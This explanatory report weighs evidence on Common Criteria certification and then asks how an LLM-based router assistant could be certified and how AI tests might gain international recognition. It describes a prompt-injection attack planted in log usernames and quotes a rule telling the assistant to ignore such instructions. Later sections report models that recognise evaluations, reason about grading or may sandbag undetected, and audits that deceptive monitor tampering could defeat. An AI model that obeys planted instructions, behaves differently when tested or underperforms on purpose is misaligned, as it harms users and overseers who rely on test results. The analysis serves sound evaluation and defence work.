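The average of two or three fixes is also less reliable than it sounds. NIAP had not systematically collected data on flaws and fixes, which its officials blamed on nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. In its reply to the audit, the Defense Department said that most of NIAP's figures from 2004 and 2005 came from informally asking laboratories for statistics to use in presentations. The average probably came from the same queries.

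GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting and publishing summary figures, which would not have to reveal any vendor's secrets. The Defense Department agreed and said that NIAP had begun gathering detailed data through monthly status reports and was designing an end-of-evaluation report to record every change to a product.

This effort did not last. According to GAO's follow-up, the department said in 2007 that NIAP had concentrated on reorganizing its oversight and planning vendor fees, which meant redesigning the data collection. In August 2009 NIAP was overhauling the program and expected a new plan for the data to take several years. A year later it was still not collecting data on how effective its tests were. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented, but was satisfied with NIAP's response to its other recommendation, on vendor training.

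### A neighbouring program that did count

NIST's validation program for cryptography has published the kind of figures that NIAP did not. It tests *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that performs encryption, against the FIPS 140 standard instead of the Common Criteria.

Annabelle Lee, director of the FIPS testing program, reported that about half the modules submitted had security flaws (Route Fifty, *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*, 2002). LinuxSecurity's article of the same title reports flaws in 80 of 164 modules and 88 of 332 algorithms. The module flaws involved physical security, random number generation or key handling.

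By 2011, 61 percent of modules had flaws, which vendors corrected during testing, according to NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. NIST's *CAVP handout* reports flaws in 8 percent of algorithms, down from about a quarter in 2002. The definitions may have changed between the two counts, or vendors may have learned to check their work before submitting it, since an algorithm test has a known right answer.

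NIST concluded that without the program, the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes that vendors would have shipped every flaw the laboratories found, but some vendors may submit unfinished work because they expect the laboratory to find the mistakes. Even so, these figures are the best available evidence that independent testing removes flaws from security products. NIST collected them every quarter from commercial laboratories, so confidentiality probably would not have prevented NIAP from collecting similar figures.

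Evaluation can also help by keeping bad products off the list of certified products. ANSSI's *Retours d'expérience*, a slide deck on French certification, gives the number of products that did not get a certificate under CSPN, a shorter French evaluation that is separate from the Common Criteria. Research based on such lists leaves these products out.

### Matching certificates to known flaws

The sec-certs paper by Janovsky and colleagues is the largest study of outcomes. They compared certificates with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of publicly reported flaws. For each certificate, their program searched for a product record with the same vendor, a matching version number and a very similar name. It then linked the certificate to every flaw listed under that record. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found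 that 89 percent were correct.

Of 1,631 active certificates, 88 had at least one matched flaw, as did 274 of 3,725 archived ones. Together that is about 7 percent, but the program found a product record for only 684 certificates, or 13 percent, and roughly half of those had a known flaw. The certificates without a record may cover secure products, or products that NVD lists under another name or not at all.

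The researchers found that 59 percent of the flaws became public after certification. Laboratories can't look up unpublished flaws, so this figure is not evidence that they were careless, but buyers should expect more flaws to appear after a certificate is issued. In about 40 percent of cases, the flaw became public while the certificate was still valid.

The remaining 41 percent of flaws were public before certification. Some of the products linked to these flaws were probably not vulnerable, because the vendor may have patched the flaw without changing the version number in the product's name. The public documents usually don't show whether the vendor did this.

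The study's closest comparison between certified and uncertified products is of their types of flaw. The most common flaws in certified products were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for data, followed by failures to check input properly. The eight most common types in earlier researchers' ranking of flaws in open-source projects were all among the top 15 for certified products. Certified products therefore have the same kinds of programming mistakes as other software, but the comparison does not show whether they have fewer of them.

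### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with stricter assurance requirements had fewer or less serious flaws while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which measures whether products that rank higher on one scale tend to rank higher on another. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), and 0 means no tendency either way. They measured severity by averaging the standard scores that NVD assigns to flaws.

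| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Laboratory's own testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Interface description | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Version control, methods | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Version control, items covered | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Procedure for handling reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

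The correlation between EAL and the number of flaws is so weak that it could easily be due to chance. But even a real effect would produce a small correlation, because most certificates had no matched flaws and so tie for the same rank. The weak correlation is therefore not good evidence that the levels make no difference.

The link with severity is clearer. The researchers call it "strong", but "moderate" would be more accurate, because a correlation of −0.28 leaves more than 90 percent of the variation in the severity ranks unexplained. The correlation is also based on far fewer products (at most 362 certificates), because only a product with at least one flaw has an average severity.

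The last row shows that, unexpectedly, products whose vendors had an evaluated procedure for handling reported flaws tended to have slightly more flaws, and more serious ones. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they did not report this as a finding. Based on their figures, a test for positive correlations would have found the link with the number of flaws unlikely to be due to chance. Vendors with such a procedure may publish more of the flaws they learn about, which is a likelier explanation than the procedure making software worse. If so, a high count partly reflects the vendor's honesty.

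### What the study could not see

The researchers left smartcards out of these calculations. They had found only two distinct smartcard flaws, ROCA and the one in Google's Titan key, affecting 23 certificates. The smartcard industry does not mainly report flaws through NVD, so this low number is not evidence of security. If high assurance levels improve security anywhere, they probably do so in smartcards, where this study can't detect the effect.

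The program also counted flaws outside the boundary of the evaluation. If the H40's certificate excluded its web interface, a flaw in that interface would still count against the certified product. This is reasonable for measuring what customers experience, but it makes the laboratories look worse than they are. However, NVD is incomplete, so the true number of flaws is probably higher than the study's count.

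The correlations combine all the remaining product types, so an operating system and a simple data filter appear in the same ranking. Most importantly, the study has no control group of uncertified products, so it can compare EAL2 with EAL4 but cannot show whether either is better than no evaluation.

### Reading the maintenance reports

To see how vendors dealt with flaws after certification, Janovsky and colleagues searched for products that had a known flaw before a maintenance update. They found 25 such updates and read them all. Each contained some analysis of vulnerabilities, but three patterns worried the researchers:

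- One vendor had revised its guidance so that a vulnerable feature, off by default, would stay off. The feature apparently remained in the product.
- Another vendor used an update to fix three flaws three years after certification. All three had been public before the product got its certificate.
- Several vendors argued that the flaws lay outside the Target of Evaluation. They gave their reasons in the Impact Analysis Report, which is confidential.

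Any of these decisions could have been sensible. For example, disabling a feature protects customers who follow the guidance. But outsiders cannot check the arguments about the boundary, and 25 updates are too few to show how common each pattern is.

An earlier study, *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, 2014), suggested that certified products under maintenance are less likely to have known flaws. The researchers manually checked database products certified at EAL4+ against the NVD. Of those under a maintenance agreement, 25 percent had known flaws, compared with 85 percent of the rest. Among operating systems under maintenance, 22 percent had known flaws.

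The gap for databases is large, but Kaluvuri and colleagues do not state how many products the percentages are based on. Their chart of databases at this level under version 3.1 has only about a dozen entries. Kaluvuri and colleagues also do not claim that the flaws were in the evaluated configuration. Products under maintenance may be newer versions, which researchers have had less time to examine. Both groups of databases had certificates, so the comparison concerns maintenance rather than certification itself.

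### When one flaw counts many times

Smartcards need a different kind of analysis because a single chip can be used in dozens of certified products. *Chain of trust*, a later paper by Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), maps 2,712 references between 5,394 certified products. It uses a trained program to separate references that indicate a shared component from those that only name an older version, with about 90% accuracy.

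About 62 percent of smartcards reused a component from another certified product, compared with under 3 percent of products unrelated to smartcards. Ten components affected 23 percent of all valid smartcards. The component with the widest reach, an Infineon chip with the library vulnerable to ROCA, was used directly or indirectly by 77 other products.

The researchers studied 15 clusters of connected products to estimate how far a future flaw might spread. They left out the largest cluster, which had 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. On average, a serious flaw in the most widely used component could reach about 70 percent of a cluster's products.

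Components with a wider reach tended to have higher assurance levels (rank correlation 0.23). Counting flaws is therefore a poor way to measure success at high levels, because one missed flaw there can do more damage than many flaws in ordinary products.

Janovsky and colleagues also checked how old the reused evaluations were. The German and Dutch schemes call for the components of a composite product to be re-examined every 18 months. One percent of Dutch certificates relied on an older evaluation, compared with 23 percent of German ones. The true German figure could be lower, because certification bodies do not publish every re-assessment.

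Vendors sometimes responded to a newly discovered flaw by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the flaw. That can be the only option for a chip that nobody can update. A certificate renewed after a flaw is discovered therefore does not always mean that the product was repaired.

### Cause or selection

The link between higher levels and less severe flaws has at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications for buyers.

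One explanation is that evaluation removes serious flaws. The fixes reported to GAO and NIST's figures make this plausible, and the search for vulnerabilities does become more demanding at higher levels. But if this were the whole explanation, the requirements for testing and vulnerability analysis should have the strongest links with severity. The links for version control are just as strong, although it doesn't find programming mistakes. This comparison isn't decisive, because a higher EAL raises many requirements at once, making their links with severity hard to separate.

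Another possibility is that careful vendors choose higher levels. A company that already documents its design and tracks every change can reach EAL4 more cheaply than a disorganized one, and it probably also writes better software. This would explain the result for version control. Buyers could then still learn something about a vendor from its certificate, but forcing a careless vendor through the same evaluation would help much less than the correlation suggests. Selection can also work the other way, as it did with the website seals, if weak vendors are the most eager to get certified.

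The remaining explanation is unequal scrutiny. Few outsiders can get hold of a specialized military product, so its flaws may never become public. In widely used products, by contrast, researchers report so many minor flaws that the average severity falls. If those products also tend to have higher assurance levels, they would look safer on this measure without being safer.

All three probably contribute, but the published data cannot show how much each does. There is fairly good evidence that evaluators find and remove some flaws, but weak evidence that a higher EAL makes a product safer, so buyers should not treat the level as a prediction of how secure the product is.

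Certification bodies could learn more by combining the number of flaws found during an evaluation with the number found afterward. If the laboratory found three flaws in the H40 and outsiders later discovered nine more that had been there all along, the evaluation caught at most a quarter of the product's flaws. Outsiders can already count the flaws discovered later, and the end-of-evaluation report that the Defense Department described in 2006 would have supplied the laboratory's count.

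## What would have to be specified to certify an AI model

A laboratory can call something a flaw in the H40 because Halden's Security Target states what the router should do. Writing such a document for an AI model is much harder, even when the model is used for a modest task.

Suppose Halden wants to sell an assistant for the H40. If an administrator asks why the Lyon office is offline, the assistant reads the router's logs and answers. It can also change settings if asked. The assistant uses a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Halden pays the model's developer for access to it.

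The assistant adds a risk that the router alone did not have. The H40 logs every failed login, including the username. An attacker can try to log in with a username worded as an instruction to turn on remote access, and the assistant may follow it when it reads the log. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

### Filling in the Security Target

| Part of the ST | Halden's possible entry |
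|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will read |
| Assumptions | Administrators are trustworthy, and the model's developer protects its own servers |
| Objective | The assistant takes orders only from the administrator |
| Functional requirement 1 | The administrator must confirm every change to the settings |
| Functional requirement 2 | The assistant ignores instructions that it finds in logs |
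| Target of Evaluation | To be decided |

Most of this would be familiar to an evaluator, who could test the confirmation step much like the H40's lockout. The difficult entries are the TOE boundary and the logging requirement.

The narrowest boundary would contain only the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. This is attractive for the same reason as certifying a smartcard chip, because many products could then rely on one evaluation. But a chip's library should compute a valid signature in every card, while a model's responses depend heavily on what Halden builds around it:

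- The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each request. Halden's might tell it to treat logs as data and never as orders.
- *Tools* let the model act. Without them it can only mislead the administrator, but with a tool for changing settings it can open the router to an attacker.
- *Filters* are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, so the product may pass a test that the bare model fails.
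- *Sampling settings* control how much chance enters into the choice of each word. The same log might produce a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth.

For Halden's customers, the TOE therefore has to be the whole assistant, including specific versions of the weights, system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings. A certificate for the weights alone would cover a product that none of them uses. Certifying only the weights would make more sense for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove the prompt and filters.

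Including the model in the boundary requires more work. Another company that builds a product on the same model would need its own evaluation, though it could reuse some results. Because Halden does not have the weights, it would need the developer to promise to keep a particular version running, and the laboratory would need a way to check that the developer had done so. If Halden instead put the model in the operational environment, the ST would contain only an assumption that the most important component works.

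### Which changes make a new version

Under the Common Criteria's usual rule, any change takes a product outside its certificate. For an assistant, that includes changes that few customers would notice:

| Change | What it could affect |
|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Any answer |
| Storing the weights less precisely, to save computing power | Any answer, usually slightly |
| A new sentence in the system prompt | How the model treats everything it reads afterwards |
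| A new tool | What a bad answer can do |
| An updated filter | Which attacks get through and which harmless requests fail |
| Different sampling settings | How often rare answers appear |

Assurance continuity depends on separating minor changes from major ones. When Halden patches the H40, it can argue that the lockout does not depend on the changed code. It cannot make a similar argument for retrained weights, because nobody can reliably tell from the changed numbers which answers will change. A certification body would have to treat retraining as a major change and ask for new tests. A new tool should also count as a major change if it lets the assistant do something the laboratory never examined.

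Filters present the patch dilemma again, because the agency will want an updated filter the same day someone publishes a new way to plant instructions. For software that changes constantly, Patel raises the possibility of certifying a small, stable core and accepting that everything around it will change. The weights could be that core, but then the certificate would not cover the prompt and filters, which prevent much of the bad behavior.

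Patel also suggests publishing the evaluated configuration in a form that a machine can check. This would suit an assistant well, because the certificate could list a digital fingerprint of each part and the agency's software could check the running system against the list, provided the developer supplied a trustworthy fingerprint of the model on its servers.

### Requirements that nobody can list

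Patel observes that requirements in a Protection Profile can be precise only if what they cover can be listed. A vendor claims certain cipher suites, versions or key sizes, and the evaluator checks each one. Halden cannot list the instructions its assistant should ignore, because an attacker can write them in any language, split them between two log entries or disguise them as an error message.

According to Patel, a component that has learned its behavior causes trouble at each step. Its behavior can't be written out as a list, and its version changes whenever its weights do. People discover its typical failures, such as those caused by inputs designed to fool it or situations unlike its training, rather than specifying them in advance. Patel finds it unclear what a functional requirement should assert even for a classifier, which only sorts inputs into categories. A language model is harder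 because its answers are open-ended.

ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, emphasizes randomness more. It says the Common Criteria are based on determinism, the principle that a given input produces a predictable output, and that LLMs violate this principle. Randomness is probably the smaller problem, because Halden could remove most of it through the sampling settings and the evaluator would still not know how the assistant responds to a log with different wording.

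A fair test is also possible when a system's outputs are random. Part 4 of the standard, which ISO (2026) reissued in May, is a framework for specifying "objective, repeatable and reproducible" evaluation methods. Two laboratories can get comparable results from such a system if they agree on how to choose the trials, how many to run and what failure rate to accept.

Moving to a higher assurance level would help less for an AI model than it does for a router. At EAL4, an evaluator might find Halden's forgotten maintenance account in the login code. But if training has left a model with a phrase that makes it obey anyone, that phrase does not appear in the source code, because the code that runs a model is largely the same whether the model behaves well or badly.

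Halden therefore cannot show that its assistant never obeys a planted instruction, but it could claim that the assistant obeys such instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 trials of a specified kind, and the laboratory could test that claim.

### What a clean test can prove

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

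With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a tool that a few administrators use, but the model's developer may also offer it to the public. At 100 million uses a day, the same result is compatible with 100,000 failures a day:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
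| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 in 1,000. Computers can run millions of trials, but a person or program also has to judge the answers, and once the failure rate is low enough, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the model's failures.

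The formula also requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. A laboratory might reach 3,000 by running 300 different logs ten times each. If the assistant either always or never fails on a given log, these count as only 300 trials, and the bound rises to one in 100. Standards bodies have started to write rules for such tests. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a draft international standard described in a notice from the Greek standards body ELOT, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, which include LLMs.

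Attackers choose their inputs, so random trials don't represent the requests they send. A sentence that makes the model fail might turn up by chance in only one request in a billion. At 100 million uses a day, ordinary users would trigger it about once every ten days, and 3,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who discovers the sentence can use it in every request and publish it for others.

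Attackers can also keep trying, so a failure rate that sounded acceptable for ordinary use can make an attack very likely to succeed. If a planted instruction works once in 1,000 attempts and the attacker can make 3,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

A certificate for the assistant would therefore need to state separately the failure rate in ordinary use and the effort needed to deliberately make it fail. The Common Criteria already separates functional testing from vulnerability analysis. But no statistical bound like 3/*n* exists for the second result, which depends on how well the evaluators search for ways to make the assistant fail.

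### When behavior in tests differs from behavior in use

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, measures whether a model succeeds every time, across repeated runs and closely related versions of the same task. In one task, the model must count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Some other AI tests give a model credit if it solves a difficult task at least once in several attempts. According to the benchmark's introduction, few leading benchmarks measure consistency across either runs or versions, although people need high confidence in a model before they can rely on it for critical tasks.

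A requirement in Halden's ST would have to specify how many runs and variants the assistant must get right. Suppose the assistant has a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent run. In five runs it is almost certain to be right at least once, but an administrator who asks the same question every morning needs it to be right every time, and the chance of that is only 0.95⁵, or 77 percent.

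A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. An LLM can pick up clues from the wording of a request or from an implausible scenario, whereas the H40 cannot distinguish an evaluator's laptop from a customer's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

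The outside evaluator Apollo similarly said that because the model showed more awareness of being evaluated, its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend), as Transformer reported. OpenAI also wrote that it would probably fail to catch the model secretly underperforming on purpose. In November, the system card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

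This limits what a laboratory can conclude, even though it does not prove that the models behave worse when nobody is testing them. Running more trials does not remove that limit. If a model recognizes every trial as a test, 300 million clean results bound its failure rate in tests but not its failure rate in use.

This also weakens one of the advantages of exact conformance, which is that the tests are public. If a laboratory published its tests for an AI model, they could end up in the model's training data or become easier to recognize. The laboratory could keep some tests secret or take them from records of real use, but buyers would then be less able to check its work.

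### Secure products and safe behavior

A "certified AI" could be certified for conventional security or for safety of behavior. Conventional security covers who can log in to the assistant, whether an intruder can steal the weights, and whether the connection to the developer's servers is encrypted. The Common Criteria has handled such questions for decades. Safety of behavior covers what the model does when everything around it works as intended, including whether it gives dangerous advice or obeys the wrong person.

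Developers need to protect a model from theft as well as keep it from misbehaving, since even a perfectly behaved model could be stolen. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model), which protect against theft but would not stop a model from misbehaving. To address misbehavior, the overview also lists monitoring of everything the model does and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

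Prompt injection belongs to both categories, since the attacker uses the model's behavior to get past the product's security. Other failures involve no attacker. If the assistant misdiagnoses the fault in Lyon and the administrator shuts down a working link, evaluators doing an ordinary security evaluation would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

### What the Common Criteria community is doing

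The proposals at the ICCC in Rome, which ended on 1 October 2026, differ mainly in how much of a model's behavior an evaluation would cover.

*Strategies for CC Compliance*, the talk about determinism, offers a way to certify products now, at EAL2, by treating the LLM as a component outside the security functions. A conventional "mediator" program stands between the model and anything important. In Halden's case, the mediator would check each command from the model against a list of permitted commands, which the laboratory could test entry by entry, and ask the administrator to confirm it. This is good engineering because it limits the damage however the model behaves, but the certificate would give no assurance about the model's advice. An administrator who confirms everything would also lose much of the protection. For the longer term, the talk proposes add-on packages for Protection Profiles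 that define guardrails for the model's outputs.

ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) presents a modular profile for systems based on machine learning. ICCC lists the speaker as the director of an AI testing laboratory at the French company CLR Labs. The profile relies on traditional penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets, which a draft European standard defines, whereas most current work tries to exploit the model itself. Laboratories already have the skills for traditional penetration testing, but evaluators who do not also attack the model through the text it reads will miss the malicious username in Halden's log.

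France's ANSSI started a working group in 2025 with French laboratories and other organizations. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the group has produced methods that are based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, and are not tied to a particular use or assurance level. ANSSI wants international approval for the methods.

ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", deals directly with attacks on models, but its attack potential table covers only image recognition, such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, a notice from the British standards body BSI (not the German agency with the same initials), explains why evaluators need the table. They have to search public sources for known attacks, and from 2022 to 2024 researchers published about 2,750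 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow". That is too many to work through in an evaluation that should take a few months.

The new table would let evaluators discard attacks that need more effort than the product has to resist. It would adapt the five existing factors to deep learning, for example by counting computing time, the number of queries to the model, and how noticeable the manipulation is. The British notice gives three examples:

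| Product | Attacks the laboratory would concentrate on |
|---|---|
| Image recognition for personal use | Attacks by someone with little or no knowledge of the model |
| Automatic checkout that recognizes goods | Physical tricks that work in a shop, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one |
| Object detection for self-driving cars | Attacks by someone who knows the training data, the model's design and its defences |

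This is a sensible way to ration evaluators' time, but many of the factors would need different values for text. For example, a planted log entry only has to reach the model, whereas a sticker has to work under real lighting and camera angles.

The standard is also far from finished. In *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025), the ISO working group told the editors to prepare a first working draft by November 2025. *ISO/IEC WD 25959*, the project's entry at the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that the working draft reached the end of its comment stage on 25 February 2026. ISO still listed it at that point in June. The remaining steps are the committee draft, the international draft and final approval.

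ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) reports that eight national bodies backed the project and that its eight editors come from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States. The editors were still developing attack scenarios. The talk was also due to cover LLMs and AI agents, which act with little supervision, though the standard's scope mentions neither. Testing the scores on an actual product is only a possible future project, so nobody yet knows whether two laboratories would score the same attack similarly.

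Much of the conference debate was about how AI affects the evaluation of ordinary products. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* warns that vendors who develop with AI make products too complex for human evaluators to understand with the usual resources. It adds that attackers can use AI to compare a patched program with the old version and find vulnerabilities within minutes, which makes slow patching more dangerous. A panel, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, was to discuss whether evaluators who rely on AI might lose their skills. An official from Italy's cybersecurity agency argued in *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) that certification should evolve rather than be replaced.

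The project closest to Patel's question is ISO/IEC 26160. According to ISO, the project will add notes on AI to the standard's assurance requirements and the evaluators' work units, and will consider a new class of functional requirements for AI. Such a class could give Halden an agreed wording for the rule about logs. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 26160* dates the project's registration to 3 February 2026, so vendors will probably have to write their own requirements for some time.

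## What the record predicts for internationally recognized AI tests

No government has publicly committed to accepting another government's AI test results. Several governments test AI models, and a network of their institutes compares methods, but AI has no equivalent of the CCRA. Allies may have confidential agreements to accept each other's results, but Halden could not use one to sell its assistant abroad.

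### AI testing in December 2026

The closest thing to an international testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AI Security Institute.

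The network has run three joint testing exercises. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one in which institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise covered agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The United States is the only member missing from the published lists of participants in these two exercises.

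The exercises are meant to bring testing methods closer together. In 2026 the network also completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks), which settings to record, how to score answers and how to get a model to perform at its best. AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations more comparable. Governments need comparability before they can recognize each other's test results, but the network's members have not promised to act on those results. NIST (2026), which houses the US institute, called the consensus from a December 2025 meeting "preliminary" and said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

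Under a US executive order of June 2026, officials can spend up to a month checking a leading AI model for dangers to national security before its developer releases it (Newsday, 2026). Participation is voluntary. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the White House to publish the framework behind the order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the process has in effect become licensing, because the administration used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market.

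Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then signed the White House Accord in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out.

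The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Under the Code, companies disclose some information privately to the regulator or to firms that build on their models, so a government outside the EU may never see it.

Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills, none of which is law, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. They differ in who would examine the models:

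| Proposal | Who would examine the models | How the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Order from the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refuse the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Persuade a federal court |

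*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic's draft. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to hold a government licence, while Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The researchers stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

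| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some company documents | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, or anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Parts of the model's inner workings, training records, safety documents and staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
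| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything in the company, including the model's weights | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers, meaning those with models at most about a year behind the best. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Auditors had tried AAL-1, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

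Like an EAL, an AAL grades the depth of the examination, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Buyers misread EALs for years and could easily misread a certificate that says "AAL-3" the same way. The proposal improves on EALs in one way, by listing what each level cannot detect, which buyers of certified routers have to work out for themselves.

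The AALs also apply to whole companies, whereas the proposals from the Common Criteria community, such as ANSSI's, apply to products. Halden's assistant could therefore have a certificate based on the French method while the company that developed its model has an AAL-2 audit, and neither would replace the other.

### Seven predictions

The history of the Common Criteria suggests seven predictions for AI testing. It is only one case, so each prediction needs a reason to expect the same mechanism to operate again and an observation that would show it is wrong.

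| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Developers will have auditors check the narrowest claims that the rules allow. | Most audits cover whole products and the company's internal use of its models, although no rule requires this. |
| Auditors whom developers choose and pay will be more lenient than others. | In models with planted flaws, they find as many flaws as auditors assigned by a government. |
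| Governments will first recognize only shallow tests that are easy to repeat. | The first agreement covers audits at AAL-2 or higher. |
| Governments will exempt security uses and keep security tests to themselves. | A public agreement obliges members to accept foreign results on weapons-related abilities, including for security uses. |
| Recognition will be deeper within regions than between them. | The EU and the United States accept the same audit reports in full. |
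| Results will remain in use after the developer has changed the model. | Schemes suspend results within days of a significant change. |
| Tests named in an agreement will become outdated before members replace them. | Members replace several such tests in a row while the tests can still distinguish the leading models. |

AI differs from routers and smartcards in ways that could make some of these predictions fail. There are few frontier developers, they can update a model for all customers at once, their models can harm people who never bought them, and the science of testing AI is younger.

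### Narrow claims

Halden could narrow the H40's evaluation by leaving components outside the boundary. An AI developer can also choose which version the auditor sees, which risks to examine and how long the audit lasts. Developers and evaluators almost always settle these terms in confidential contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues, and most assessments so far have tested what a model can do without examining the company that developed it.

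Buyers are unlikely to correct this. The agency that buys the H40 suffers from its flaws, but the victims of an AI failure may have no connection to the buyer. The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A company that licenses a model for its call centre has little reason to pay for an audit of that risk. The SAFE AI Act would give developers a stronger reason to pay for one, because it would make them liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

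A law can also leave room for narrow claims. Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a large developer writes its own safety framework and hires a third party each year to check that it complies with that framework. Much like a Security Target, the framework sets what is checked, so a developer can make the check easier to pass by promising less.

The best reason to doubt the prediction is that the United States largely solved this problem for routers by requiring exact conformance to a shared profile. Under the July bill, the regulator would similarly set minimum requirements for the frameworks. For the largest developers, the bill goes further and would require a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

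That standard is broad and much vaguer than a router profile. Two laboratories should agree on whether the H40's lockout works, but two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of mass deaths. Regulators may have to choose between narrow tests that produce the same result everywhere and broad judgements that vary between verifiers.

### Auditors paid by developers

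Under the accord, the six companies will choose their own auditors, much as vendors choose laboratories under Common Criteria. There is little evidence that this choice made Common Criteria laboratories lenient. Financial auditing provides a clearer warning. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $27 million from consulting for Enron and $25 million from auditing it. Brundage and colleagues cite this as a case where dependence on a client damaged an auditor's objectivity.

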